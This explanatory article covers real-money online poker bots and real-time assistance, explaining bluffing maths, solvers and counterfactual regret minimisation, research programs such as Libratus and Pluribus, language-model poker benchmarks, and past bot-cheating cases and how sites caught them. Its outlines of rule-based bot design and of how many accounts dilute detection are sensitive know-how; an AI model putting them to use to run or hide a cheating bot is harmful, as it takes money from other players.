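# Real-money poker bots and real-time assistance in online poker

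## Money, solvers and bots in online poker

Online poker is played for real money over the internet. A site uses software to deal the cards, seats players at a digital table under usernames, and keeps a small share of what they bet. Players compete against each other, not the site, so whatever one player wins comes from the others. Kit Chellel, the reporter interviewed in Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*, put the sites' revenue at about three billion dollars a year and total bets at perhaps a hundred billion or more.

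Sites generally require players to make their own decisions, and players break that rule in two main ways. Some run a bot, which is software that plays by itself. Others make the plays themselves but get outside help with their decisions during a hand, which players call real-time assistance, or RTA. Programs have beaten leading professionals in research matches. How much a cheat can earn with such programs depends on how the game works and where the money at a table comes from.

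### How a hand runs

The usual game is no-limit Texas hold'em. Before the deal, two players post forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so every hand starts with money in the pot. The blinds rotate around the table, so a player who only waits for good cards slowly loses chips. Each player then receives two private cards, the hole cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three shared cards (the flop) come face up, then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage.

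If nobody has bet, a player may check on their turn, which means betting nothing. A player facing a bet may fold and give up the hand, call by matching the bet, or raise it. In "no-limit" poker, a player can bet up to their whole stack of chips. The hand ends when all but one player have folded or when the last round of betting is over. In the second case, the remaining players show their cards, and the player with the best five-card hand from the seven cards available to them wins the pot.

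Players also count money in big blinds (bb) and measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100. For example, someone who wins $20 over 400 hands with a $2 big blind has won 10 big blinds, or 2.5 bb/100.

Players cannot see each other's hole cards. To a player who knows only his own two cards, an opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card combinations, and the only evidence of which is how the opponent has bet. A strong player therefore thinks about the opponent's range, which is every hand he could hold at that point and how likely each one is. The opponent does the same, so a player who bets only with good cards reveals when he has them.

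### Why a good strategy bluffs

A bluff is a bet with a weak hand that wins if better hands fold. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) shows that bluffing pays even against an opponent who has no psychology. In the paper's game, two players each put in a dollar and roll a hidden die, and the higher number wins. The first player may bet one more dollar or pass, and the second may call or fold. The second player knows the first player's strategy in advance and responds to it perfectly.

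A first player who bets only with 4, 5 or 6 loses about 3 cents a hand, which is worse than never betting. Betting only with 1, 5 or 6 wins between 5 and 6 cents. The best plan is to always bet with 5 or 6 and to bet with 1 two times in three. It wins about 9 cents a hand, even against an opponent who knows the plan.

A single poker bet can illustrate the same logic. Two players have reached the river with $100 in the pot. One player holds either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and the other holds a hand that beats only a bluff. The first player bets $100, the size of the pot.

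- A bluff risks $100 to win $100. If the caller folds more than half the time, the bettor profits from bluffing with anything, so the caller must call half the time.
- A call risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet. It breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff, so the bettor should make one bluff for every two bets with a strong hand.

At these frequencies, bluffs earn nothing on average, but they increase what strong hands win. A strong hand wins $100 when the opponent folds and $200 when he calls, or $150 on average. If the bettor never bluffed, opponents would soon stop calling, and his strong hands would win only $100 each.

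The right frequencies change with the size of the bet. Zolotow (2019), in *Thoughts on Game Theory*, gives the share of bets that should be bluffs as the bet divided by the sum of the pot and twice the bet. The share of the time the caller must continue is the pot divided by the sum of the pot and the bet. According to a chart in the magazine Card Player, the caller must continue 80% of the time against a bet of a quarter of the pot, and only 17% of such bets should be bluffs. How often a player should bluff with a given weak hand also depends on how many strong hands the player could have. In an example from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a player who appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time should make a pot-size bluff with one in six losing hands, which again gives one bluff for every two strong bets.

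### Equilibrium, exploitation and solvers

The thirds and halves in the river example form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his own strategy. Poker players call an equilibrium strategy GTO, for "game-theory optimal". In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the two take turns in each seat. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium by its exploitability. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) defines this as how much worse the strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its most damaging opponent.

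The guarantee behind GTO play is narrower than players suggest. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) cites a theorem as the basis for computing equilibria, but that theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gains equal the other's losses. Online tables often seat six or more, and the site takes a share, so the players as a group lose money. A near-equilibrium strategy may still win a lot at such a table, but there is no proof that it won't lose.

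Exploitative play departs from equilibrium to win more from a particular opponent's mistakes. Over three hands from the river example, two strong and one weak, an equilibrium bettor bets every time and collects $300 on average, however often the caller calls. A bettor who knows that the caller never folds can drop the bluff and collect $400. If the caller notices and starts folding to every bet, the same bettor collects only $200. Exploitation therefore requires information about the opponent and works only until he adjusts.

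A solver is a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy for a given situation. The user enters the shared cards, the pot, the stacks, the permitted bet sizes and a range for each player, and the solver returns how often to take each action with each hand.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the best-known method of computing such strategies, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself repeatedly, starting with random play. At each decision it compares what every action would have earned with what its current mix of actions earned, and weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. It must treat situations that differ only in cards the player cannot see as the same situation. The accumulated difference for an action is its regret, and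 in the next round the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regret. If the regrets are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and minus 20 for folding, it will call three times in four, raise once in four and never fold. The strategy of any single round may be poor, but the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, and the bound on its error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. For two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the team grouped similar hands together, which cut roughly 9 × 10^17 game states to 1.65 × 10^12, and ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. Within that simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy.

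### Where the money comes from

Players can risk money in cash games or tournaments. In a cash game, chips are worth their face value in money, and players may join or leave at any time. In a tournament, everyone pays the same entry fee and receives chips that cannot be exchanged for money. Players are eliminated when they run out of chips, and the last ones left share the prizes.

The operator earns rake, which is a share of the pot in a cash game and a fee on top of the prize money in a tournament. Players may get some of it back as rakeback, a reward for playing a lot, either from the site or through an affiliate that recruited them. Rakeback matters most to those who play many hands, and a bot can play more hands than any person.

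Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) bought records of no-limit hold'em cash games at one major site from October 2009 to September 2010 for *Beyond Chance?*. The records cover about 611,000 accounts and 456 million hands, counting each player's part in a hand separately. Of these accounts, 37.5% were ahead before rake and 32% after it. The median account played 71 hands and lost 25 big blinds, while the most active 1% of accounts played 58.5% of all hands. A small group of regulars therefore played against many people who each played a little and lost a little, though some of those people probably played more at stakes outside the sample.

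Many online poker players are recreational. They play for enjoyment and on average lose, and their losses fund the winners' profits and most of the rake. Differences in skill persist over time. Potter van Loon and colleagues took players with at least 1,000 hands in the first half of the year and ranked them by win rate relative to its statistical error. Of the top tenth who were still playing in the second half, 20.7% placed in the top tenth again, about double what chance would produce. The earlier top tenth won 6.2 big blinds per 100 hands before rake over all the hands they played in the second half.

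A win rate depends as much on the table as on the player. Card Player's *Variance* estimates that a good player has a great win rate at a cash table with three weak opponents and a small one with a single weak opponent. With no weak opponents, the player loses the rake. Even the best bot in the world would lose the rake if it played only against copies of itself.

Both winners and operators care about liquidity, the number of players and running tables at a given stake and hour. Customers who log on and see empty tables do not play, Chellel told Bloomberg. At some hours there are too few people to fill the tables. A winning regular helps by keeping a table open and paying rake on every pot he wins. But he also takes out money that recreational players might otherwise have lost more slowly, with more of it going to the site.

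### Bots, assistance, study and superusers

Complaints about cheating online often run together four different things, and one of them is allowed.

A bot reads the cards and bets, often from the screen, picks an action and clicks the button. A program that makes these decisions is a bot even if it plays badly. PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) placed even a simple "auto-folder", which throws away poor starting hands for its user, under the same permanent ban as bots. Operators can also run bots. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* require an operator that uses programs to gamble on its own behalf to tell its customers clearly. Operators must also warn customers if they may be facing other people's programs, or people using software to help them play.

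A player using real-time assistance makes the clicks but gets the decisions from another source, usually a solver or a library of stored solutions. A beginner's chart of starting hands also gives advice, so rules against assistance have to define which aids are allowed. In 2015 PokerStars allowed charts simple enough to print on a sheet of paper but banned any tool that commented on the hand in progress, even through indirect hints such as telling the player he was in a "red zone".

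Players also study with the same programs between sessions, running yesterday's hands through a solver, remembering what they can and playing the next session unaided. PokerStars at that time prohibited equilibrium programs only while its own software was open. It drew the line there, rather than at active play, because its detection methods did not distinguish an account in play from one that was only logged in. Toolmakers repeat the rule to their customers. Kuzub, in *Can I Use ICMIZER and PokerStars at the Same Time?*, tells users of the study program ICMIZER to close either program before opening the other. GGPoker, another large site, now goes further and wants players to close all third-party poker software before opening its client, according to Patrickson, in *AI Poker Bots*, an October 2026 guide on a website that earns commissions from poker rooms. Because players can use the same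 solver to study or to cheat, finding one on a computer proves little about how its owner used it.

A superuser can see opponents' hidden cards, which no solver can reveal, and hardly needs a solver. In the river example, he would call every bluff and fold to every strong hand, making about $67 on average each time he faced a bet, while a perfect honest player would average nothing. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, notes that knowing an opponent's strategy can also substantially raise a poker player's expected reward. A bot operator can try to learn opponents' strategies from records of past hands, but still has to guess their cards.

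### How long luck hides an edge

Even a clear advantage takes a long time to show in the results, because single pots are so much larger than the average profit per hand. Over 100 hands of no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation of a player's results is about 100 bb, while a strong player's average profit is perhaps 5 bb. Published estimates of the standard deviation vary and come from minor sites. PokerGods' *Poker Variance Calculator* gives 80 to 120 bb, and OddsReference gives 70 to 90 bb for six-player tables.

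The uncertainty in an average win rate, its standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. After N blocks of 100 hands it is 100/√N. To tell a 5 bb/100 winner from a player who breaks even, a common standard asks that the 5 be at least two standard errors away from zero:

5 = 2 × 100/√N, so √N = 40 and N = 1,600 blocks, or 160,000 hands.

At a $2 big blind, the expected profit over that many hands is $16,000, and two standard errors are also $16,000, so plausible results range from zero to $32,000. A true 5 bb/100 winner still passes the test only about half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. With a standard deviation of 80, the requirement falls to about 102,000 hands. Halving the edge instead raises it to 640,000.

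According to Pokertrainer's *Sample size and win rates*, a player who wins 5 bb/100 has a 6% chance of being behind after 100,000 hands, and one who wins 2 bb/100 has a 26% chance. All of these calculations assume a constant win rate, which nobody has. Card Player criticizes variance calculators for this assumption because a player's win rate changes with the number of weak players at the table. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these calculations suggest.

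Potter van Loon and colleagues found that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands, but that figure is for a whole population, in which some people play far worse than others. Identifying one modest winner takes many more hands, which is a problem for both a cheat and the site trying to catch him. A person who plays 400 hands a day needs more than a year to reach 160,000. Twenty bot accounts at the same pace together need only 20 days, so their operator soon learns whether the program wins. Each account has played only 8,000 hands by then, so the site can learn almost nothing from its profits.

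So software can supply the skill, and playing many hands can reduce the effect of luck. It is still unclear whether better play in a game of hidden information makes money when opponents may leave, the house takes a share of every pot, and the winner has to avoid notice.

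## What poker programs won in research matches

Research matches have tested only whether a program can beat professionals who have agreed to play it, with no house fee and no need for secrecy. Programs won such matches at the simplest form of hold'em in 2008 and at six-player no-limit tables by 2019.

Researchers usually give results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and ten of those equal one big blind per 100 hands (1 bb/100). Professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizable win rate.

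### From limit to no-limit hold'em

The early successes came in heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. A program called Polaris beat a team of professionals at it in 2008. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin essentially solved the game in 2015 with a program called Cepheus.

Limit hold'em has just under 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit game has more than 10^160. Early no-limit programs shrank the game by grouping similar situations, then computed a complete strategy in advance, which left large gaps in the strategy. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 bb/100 in 2015. Researchers later searched for counter-strategies to four others and found that each could lose more than 300 bb/100, compared with 75 bb/100 for a player who folds every hand.

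Moravčík and colleagues built DeepStack, which works out a new strategy at each decision instead of storing a complete one. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what every possible hand would be worth beyond that point. Each decision takes less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card. The same search for counter-strategies found no way to beat it.

In late 2016 the team recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands online against DeepStack. DeepStack won 49 bb/100. A margin that large raises doubts about the opposition, because the players as a group lost about two-thirds as fast as someone who folds every hand. Only the top three finishers earned prizes, the largest 5,000 Canadian dollars, and only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands the team had asked for. Those 11 lost less, about 39 bb/100, and the best of them lost an estimated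 7 bb/100, which was not statistically significant.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University tested their program Libratus against stronger opponents, the heads-up no-limit hold'em specialists Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. In January 2017 the four played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. Libratus finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros*.

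The chips Libratus won had no cash value. The four players shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest of his share depended on how far he finished ahead of the worst of the four. With a $100 big blind, Libratus's chip lead works out to 14.7 bb/100, which matches the margin in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The paper's P value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to luck.

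Libratus used a lot of computing power, about 25 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour), according to Brown and Sandholm in *Libratus*. Just over half went to experiments and evaluation, and about 6 million went to computing the strategy it prepared before the match. During play, each game used 50 nodes of a supercomputer.

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program, plays six-player poker, where no theorem guarantees that an equilibrium strategy avoids losing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes two experiments. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with a standard error of 2.5. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five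 copies of Pluribus. They lost about 3 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5.

The Pluribus results are weaker evidence than the Libratus match. A conventional 95% interval for the first experiment runs from just below zero to almost 10 bb/100. The result counts as significant because the test was one-sided, meaning it checked only whether Pluribus was ahead. Pluribus also came out ahead in the second experiment, which used different players, and this makes luck a less plausible explanation.

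Pluribus was also far cheaper to develop than Libratus. Preparing its strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm price at about $144 of rented computing. Libratus had needed nearly 500 times as many core hours for the same stage. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary server processors. By 2019, a gambler could afford the computing for such a program but would still have needed the code or the skill to write it.

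Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* reports that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. That assumes opponents willing to play with a $100 big blind. With a $2 big blind, the same win rate and speed of play would earn about $20 an hour.

### How the programs choose an action

Libratus and Pluribus start from a rough plan for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, and improve it during the hand.

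1. Before the match, the program simplifies the game. It considers only some bet sizes (Pluribus allows between 1 and 14, depending on the situation) and treats similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same.
2. It plays this simplified game against itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples some actions and skips most of the clearly bad ones. The result is the blueprint.
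3. Early in a real hand, it follows the blueprint. Libratus normally does this for the first two betting rounds and Pluribus only for the first.
4. After that, it searches: it computes a more detailed strategy for the position it has actually reached.
5. The strategy covers every hand the program could hold at that point, with a probability for each action. The program then looks up the hand it really has and picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

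The last step keeps the program from giving its cards away, as a player who bets only with strong hands does.

Searching is harder in poker than in chess because the value of a position depends on how both players would act with cards the other cannot see. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Rock, paper and scissors are equally good against an opponent who chooses at random. A program that searches on that assumption may therefore play rock every time, and the opponent can then win by switching to paper.

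Libratus guards against this with the blueprint, which estimates the value of each hand the opponent might hold. Libratus then looks for a new strategy that leaves the opponent no better off with any hand he could plausibly have. If he bets an amount that isn't in the blueprint, Libratus solves the position again with the real amount included, instead of rounding it to the nearest size in the blueprint. In a small test version of poker, this reduced the program's exploitability from 146.5 to 11.9 bb/100. Overnight, Libratus also computed responses to a few first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and the blueprint had handled only approximately.

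Libratus searched to the end of the hand, which takes too long with six players, so Pluribus searches only part of the way. Beyond that point, it assumes that each player may follow the blueprint or one of three versions of it that favor folding, calling or raising. A one-sided plan, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, does badly against at least one of these four strategies, so the search favors balanced play. Against copies of itself, Pluribus took about 20 seconds a hand, roughly half the time professionals usually need.

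Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, and Libratus mostly used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy. Neither really adjusts its play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. This is a sensible precaution against professionals, but an exploitative strategy would win more from a recreational player who never folds.

### Why 10,000 hands were enough

Without a correction for luck, the standard error over the 10,000 hands against five professionals would have been about 7.5 bb/100, larger than the win rate. Brown and Sandholm reduced the error with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts that amount.

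Suppose the program's position is worth $200 on average over all possible river cards, and the card that falls raises this to $500. AIVAT subtracts the $300 difference from the program's result, whatever happens afterwards. If a bad card lowers the value, AIVAT adds the difference. These corrections average out to zero over all possible cards, so they do not favor either side. Poor estimates of the position's value remove less of the luck, but they do not bias the result.

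AIVAT corrects for the program's random choices in the same way, because the researchers know how likely each one was. They also know how the program would have played every other hand it could have held, and can average over those too. They cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows how likely those were.

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the method cut the variance for Pluribus by a factor of about nine, so the 10,000 hands gave about as much precision as 90,000 uncorrected ones. The method worked better in the DeepStack match, where it reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so researchers needed 44 times fewer hands to reach the same conclusion, according to *AIVAT* (Burch et al., 2018).

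*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) demonstrates that the method can produce misleading or even contradictory results if someone chooses the value estimates after seeing the hands. Researchers therefore need to choose them before the match. This matters most for Pluribus, because Libratus and DeepStack were far enough ahead on uncorrected chips not to need the correction. A bot on a poker site wins or loses uncorrected chips, regardless of how well it played.

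### What a poker site does not offer

The matches measured skill by removing obstacles that a bot operator would face:

- There was no rake. Under the rules of the Pluribus match, the winner of a hand collected the whole pot.
- The opponents had a reason to keep playing. Pluribus's opponents received between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results, so even a loser made money. Online, a loser pays and can leave whenever he likes.
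- The program did not have to look human. Brown and Sandholm made no effort to disguise Pluribus, and players could take as long as they wanted over a decision.
- The organizers told the humans not to use software for help and not to collude.
- Every hand began with full stacks. Pluribus and its opponents always had 100 big blinds, so nobody went broke or sat down with an awkward amount.
- Nobody had to withdraw the winnings, since the chips were only a score.

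Most people on a poker site play much worse than the professionals in these matches, so a program of the same strength might win faster there before rake. The research matches did not measure how much faster.

Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode outlining the main algorithms in Pluribus, but not the program itself. In the Pluribus paper, they explain that because people play poker commercially, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They had given the same reason for withholding Libratus. Both also owned shares in a company with an exclusive license to the earlier code that made up most of Pluribus.

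### General-purpose language models at poker

Specialized programs have kept improving since Pluribus. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, now lets researchers test their programs against its AI at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In 2022 that AI beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual competition for poker programs, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models, none of them built for poker, over 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard's AI. The models had no tools and no special instruction in strategy, and all of them lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 bb/100, while GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136. The company has an interest in showing that its product is hard to beat, but even the smallest loss was much larger than the reported uncertainty of 3 bb/100.

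GPT-5.3 made some basic errors, such as misreading about 2% of its own hands, sometimes by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. The models also tended to choose one action for each hand instead of mixing several, and GPT-5.3 reraised before the flop only with its best cards, so opponents could infer that it had a strong hand. GTO Wizard's AI does not adapt to particular opponents, so the benchmark probably understates how much a skilled human could win from these models.

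Speed and price were obstacles too. On average, GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes a hand and cost 38 cents, while a player who wins 5 bb/100 with a $2 big blind earns 10 cents a hand. Claude Opus 4.6 was faster and cheaper, at about 40 seconds and 6 cents a hand, but it lost 20 bb/100.

Clearer instructions help a great deal. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, wrote a program that describes the situation to the model, retrieves the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and rules out unreasonable actions. The model chooses among the rest. Against the same GTO Wizard AI, this at least halved the losses, or came very close to it:

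| Model | Plain instructions (bb/100) | With the advice library (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

All three models with the library lost less than Slumbot had. The models ran no solver during play, but the people who wrote the advice had learned from solvers.

Other contests match language models against each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a heads-up tournament of this kind, and Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranked GPT-5.2 first among 17 models at ten-seat tables. OpenAI's o3 won an earlier event with nine chatbots, but most of them struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. These rankings don't measure how far any of the models is from a specialized poker program.

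A model that loses 5.7 bb/100 to a near-perfect opponent could still beat recreational players, but a benchmark against that one opponent can't show whether it would. Unlike Brown and Sandholm, Li and colleagues released their code, so anyone with access to a leading language model can try it.

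## Poker bots of the 2000s and early 2010s

Bots won money on commercial poker sites years before any program could beat professionals. WinHoldEm, an early bot that anyone could buy, made its first profit in 2003, five years before Polaris beat a team of professionals at limit hold'em.

### WinHoldEm

Ray Bornert, a programmer who had worked for a maker of online casino software, wrote the poker bot WinHoldEm in 2003. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You’re a Bot* (Kushner, 2005) reports that he left it running overnight that autumn in a low-stakes tournament on Paradise Poker and found it $30 ahead in the morning. He put the bot on sale in early 2004.

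Software that analyzed poker hands cost $25. A $200 one-year subscription added the bot and a module that let customers at the same table share their hole cards. Card sharing is collusion, and it can make money even for bad players because they know cards that their opponents don't.

WinHoldEm read the cards and chips from the screen and ran them through a series of yes-or-no formulas, one for each possible action. Most buyers wrote their own formulas, often from poker manuals, and swapped them on a forum. WinHoldEm bots could thus play very differently from one another, and each played only as well as its owner's formulas allowed. Kushner reports that hackers built other bots using code by the University of Alberta's poker research group, which they had extracted from commercial training software.

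Kushner describes WinHoldEm bots collecting small pots from inexperienced players at low-limit tables, but the only winnings he reports are Bornert's $30. Bornert said he made his living selling the program. Within weeks of its release, poker sites were scanning for it and removing users before they could cash out their winnings.

Even so, a news story quoted in *Are poker ‘bots’ raking online pots?* (Hawk, 2004) described growing concern in chat rooms that bots were fleecing newcomers "and maybe even above-average players".

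### How a rule-based bot decides

The programmer Matt Mazur later published much of the design of his own bot, EVe. It played heads-up sit-and-gos on PokerStars, which are short no-limit tournaments between two players. Mazur first looked for a single formula that would turn any situation into a decision. After several weeks he gave up and wrote a large set of "if this, then that" rules, which he explains in the series of posts that includes Mazur, in *Burning Bridges and Getting Banned From Full Tilt Poker*. Before the flop, the bot worked in three steps:

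1. It read the table and simplified what it found. It sorted stacks into six size groups and opponents into types, such as aggressive players or "call stations", who call too often. It recorded earlier actions only as calls or raises and ignored the size of the raises.
2. It looked up its hand in a chart for that situation. Before the flop, suits matter only if the two cards match, so the 1,326 possible hands reduce to 169 types. The chart gave each type a chance of raising, calling or folding.
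3. It drew a random number, chose an action according to those chances and clicked the button.

In Mazur's example, the blinds are 25 and 50 chips. The bot has 2,100 chips and its opponent, a call station, has 900. Neither can lose more than 900 to the other, so the bot treats this as a game with stacks of 18 big blinds. It acts first and holds a king and a five of different suits. Under the chart, it raises 80% of the time, calls 20% and never folds.

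The charts covered about 90% of decisions before the flop. Mazur wrote special rules for the rest, including one for opponents who bet all their chips every hand. Later in the hand, the bot estimated what the opponent might hold and compared the expected value of its options. It did this partly with what Mazur (2009), in *poker bot qa round 1*, called "some glorified conditional logic". He likened the resulting bot to an intermediate player.

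Pluribus got its probabilities by playing against itself, while Mazur set his bot's by watching it play for hours and noting what to change. That process doesn't ensure that the strategy holds up against an opponent looking for its weak points. Ignoring the size of a raise, for instance, is a serious flaw. A bot that does this either folds too often to small raises, which makes it cheap to bluff, or calls large raises too often, which loses money to strong hands.

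Weak opponents rarely exploit such a flaw, and Mazur designed EVe to exploit them. It had different charts for aggressive players and call stations. For a time he used SAGE, a published equilibrium system for some preflop decisions, but he advised other bot makers against it because "an exploitative strategy will trump an optimal strategy". This is true as long as the opponent keeps making the same mistakes, and at low stakes many did.

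### What the hobbyists earned

Mazur worked on bots for almost two years, but he spent the first year on one for a different kind of game and later cringed at the memory. EVe played for small sums. In September 2008, its last full month, it mainly entered games that cost $11 plus a $0.50 fee, and it had earlier played long runs of $6 games. Mazur counted games, not hours. The bot played 40 to 50 a day, while he had usually played 10 to 15 himself, as he recalls in the posts collected with Mazur, in *How do you measure a poker bot’s success?*

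Mazur never published a total profit. An Italian article that he reposted in machine translation puts the last month's profit at $480 over 500 games, which is 96 cents a game or $16 a day. If those were all $11 games, the bot won $10.50 or lost $11.50 each time, so it needed to win 52.3% of its games to break even and won about 56.6%. Luck alone would typically move the total by about $245 over 500 games, so $480 is decent evidence of a small but real edge. Mazur thought the bot would probably never earn more than he could by playing poker himself.

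PokerStars closed Mazur's account on October 2, 2008, and seized the balance, an amount he did not disclose. The site wrote to him that it would use the money to compensate victims of cheating. Mazur did not think an opponent had reported him, since nobody had written anything suspicious in the chat. He guessed that PokerStars had detected the bot from the number of games. The following July he wrote to Full Tilt, another large site, to disclose that he had tested a bot there in about 300 low-stakes games. He asked if he could play there again as a human, but Full Tilt banned him too.

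Another hobbyist bot, PokerPirate, returned about 10% on its entry fees over 2,000 games and covered its development costs of about $1,000, according to Izbicki's *PokerPirate*. Those figures imply an average entry fee of about $5. Izbicki then stopped running the bot because he had come to see online gambling as a net loss to society. He considered the choice of game most important, and his *Exploiting the sit-and-go* advises bot makers to start by finding a game with weaknesses they can exploit.

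### Ten accounts at PokerStars

In July 2010 a player on the poker forum Two Plus Two pointed out three PokerStars accounts that played alike and moved to lower stakes after almost the same number of hands. PokerTableRatings, a website that collected players' results, then found ten such accounts, according to Marcus (2010), in *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* It compared them on six playing statistics with everyone who had played at least 100,000 hands at $0.25/$0.50 tables that year. On its measure of difference, the other suspects were all within 2.39 of one suspect account, while the closest player outside the group was 32.94 away from it.

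PokerStars closed the ten accounts the day after PokerTableRatings published its findings. PokerStars said it had been running its own investigation and had waited to avoid alerting the owners of any related accounts. The New York Times later credited a professional player, Bryan Taylor, with tipping off PokerStars. Dance (2011) reported in *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* that PokerStars returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost to the bots and gave Taylor a job.

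The Royal Flush Club's *Robots playing at Poker Stars* (2010), a post on a small blog, also gives $57,000 as the bots' profit from play, and puts their volume at around 8 million hands. If that is the total for all ten accounts, they won 71 cents per 100 hands. That is 1.4 bb/100 if they played every hand at $0.25/$0.50, and less than 0.4 bb/100 if at $1/$2. They played at both, so their win rate was somewhere in between, far below a strong professional's. Even after 8 million hands the standard error is about 0.35 bb/100, so a win rate near the bottom of that range could be luck.

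A person who plays 400 hands a day would need almost 55 years to play 8 million. Over that many hands, each dollar of rakeback per 100 hands would have brought the bots' owners $80,000, more than the bots won from other players. The blog mentions "a huge amount of rake", but no published figure shows how much of it the owners got back.

PokerTableRatings also found a habit that a good player could have exploited. When a bot had the big blind in an unraised pot and the other players checked the flop, it sometimes bet all its chips and sometimes made a smaller bet. The smaller bet was a bluff, and the bot always folded to a raise, so an opponent who knew the pattern could raise with any two cards and win the pot. But he would have to see the pattern repeatedly to learn it, and most players play too few hands for that.

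### Bots for $129 a year

In October 2010, Full Tilt acted against a different group, customers of Shanky Technologies, which openly sold a bot for $129 a year. Its co-founder, Brian Jetter, told Dance that Full Tilt had banned more than 400 of his customers and seized over $50,000 from them. Full Tilt did not comment, so both figures come only from Jetter, who had a commercial interest in the bot.

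There is no sign in Jetter's figures that his customers were getting rich. Full Tilt seized an average of about $125 per banned customer, slightly less than the price of the bot, and that was whatever was in their accounts, not necessarily profit. Jetter also estimated that the site was losing at least $70,000 a month in revenue by shutting the bots down, or about $175 per customer. If he was right, Full Tilt had been earning more from these players each month than it found in their accounts.

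Darse Billings, who had been Full Tilt's chief of data analytics and advised both large sites, told Dance that more than 90% of bots lost money. Brian Edwards, a bot maker in Florida, told The Independent that bots were "not that good yet". Shanky had still sold 5,000 copies of its bot by early 2011.

### Svenska Spel

The largest reported winnings of the period were in Sweden, where the state-owned gambling company Svenska Spel froze 14 accounts on its poker site in February 2013. The accounts had won more than $1.8 million in a year and still held $108,000, according to Gambling Update's *Svenska Spel closes 14 accounts involved in cheating allegations* (2013). Card Player's *Svenska Spel Suspends 14 Online Poker Accounts* reported that a company representative confirmed the case involved a bot.

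The Poker Practice's *Swedish Poker Bots win $1.8m, Shut Down Afterward* reports that a player had alerted Svenska Spel about four months earlier, and that the company admitted it had been slow to go to the police. The bots played at stakes from $0.25/$0.50 to $3/$6 and won most of the money in the last six months. The $1.8 million figure comes from small poker websites, which do not separate winnings at the table from rakeback or bonuses. The average is almost $130,000 per account, more than 20 times the PokerStars figure. Higher stakes explain some of that gap. Weaker opposition may also explain some of it, since Svenska Spel ran the only licensed poker site in Sweden, but nobody has published a comparison of the players.

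The police investigation found that five men had set up a company with its own premises and run their software on ten poker sites, nine of them foreign, according to Ny Teknik's *Kass’ robot played home millions in poker* (2016). The men had taken legal advice and prepared a slide presentation to recruit people who would lend their names to accounts for a commission. Investigators collected 35 terabytes of data, much of it encrypted, and found evidence of profits in the millions.

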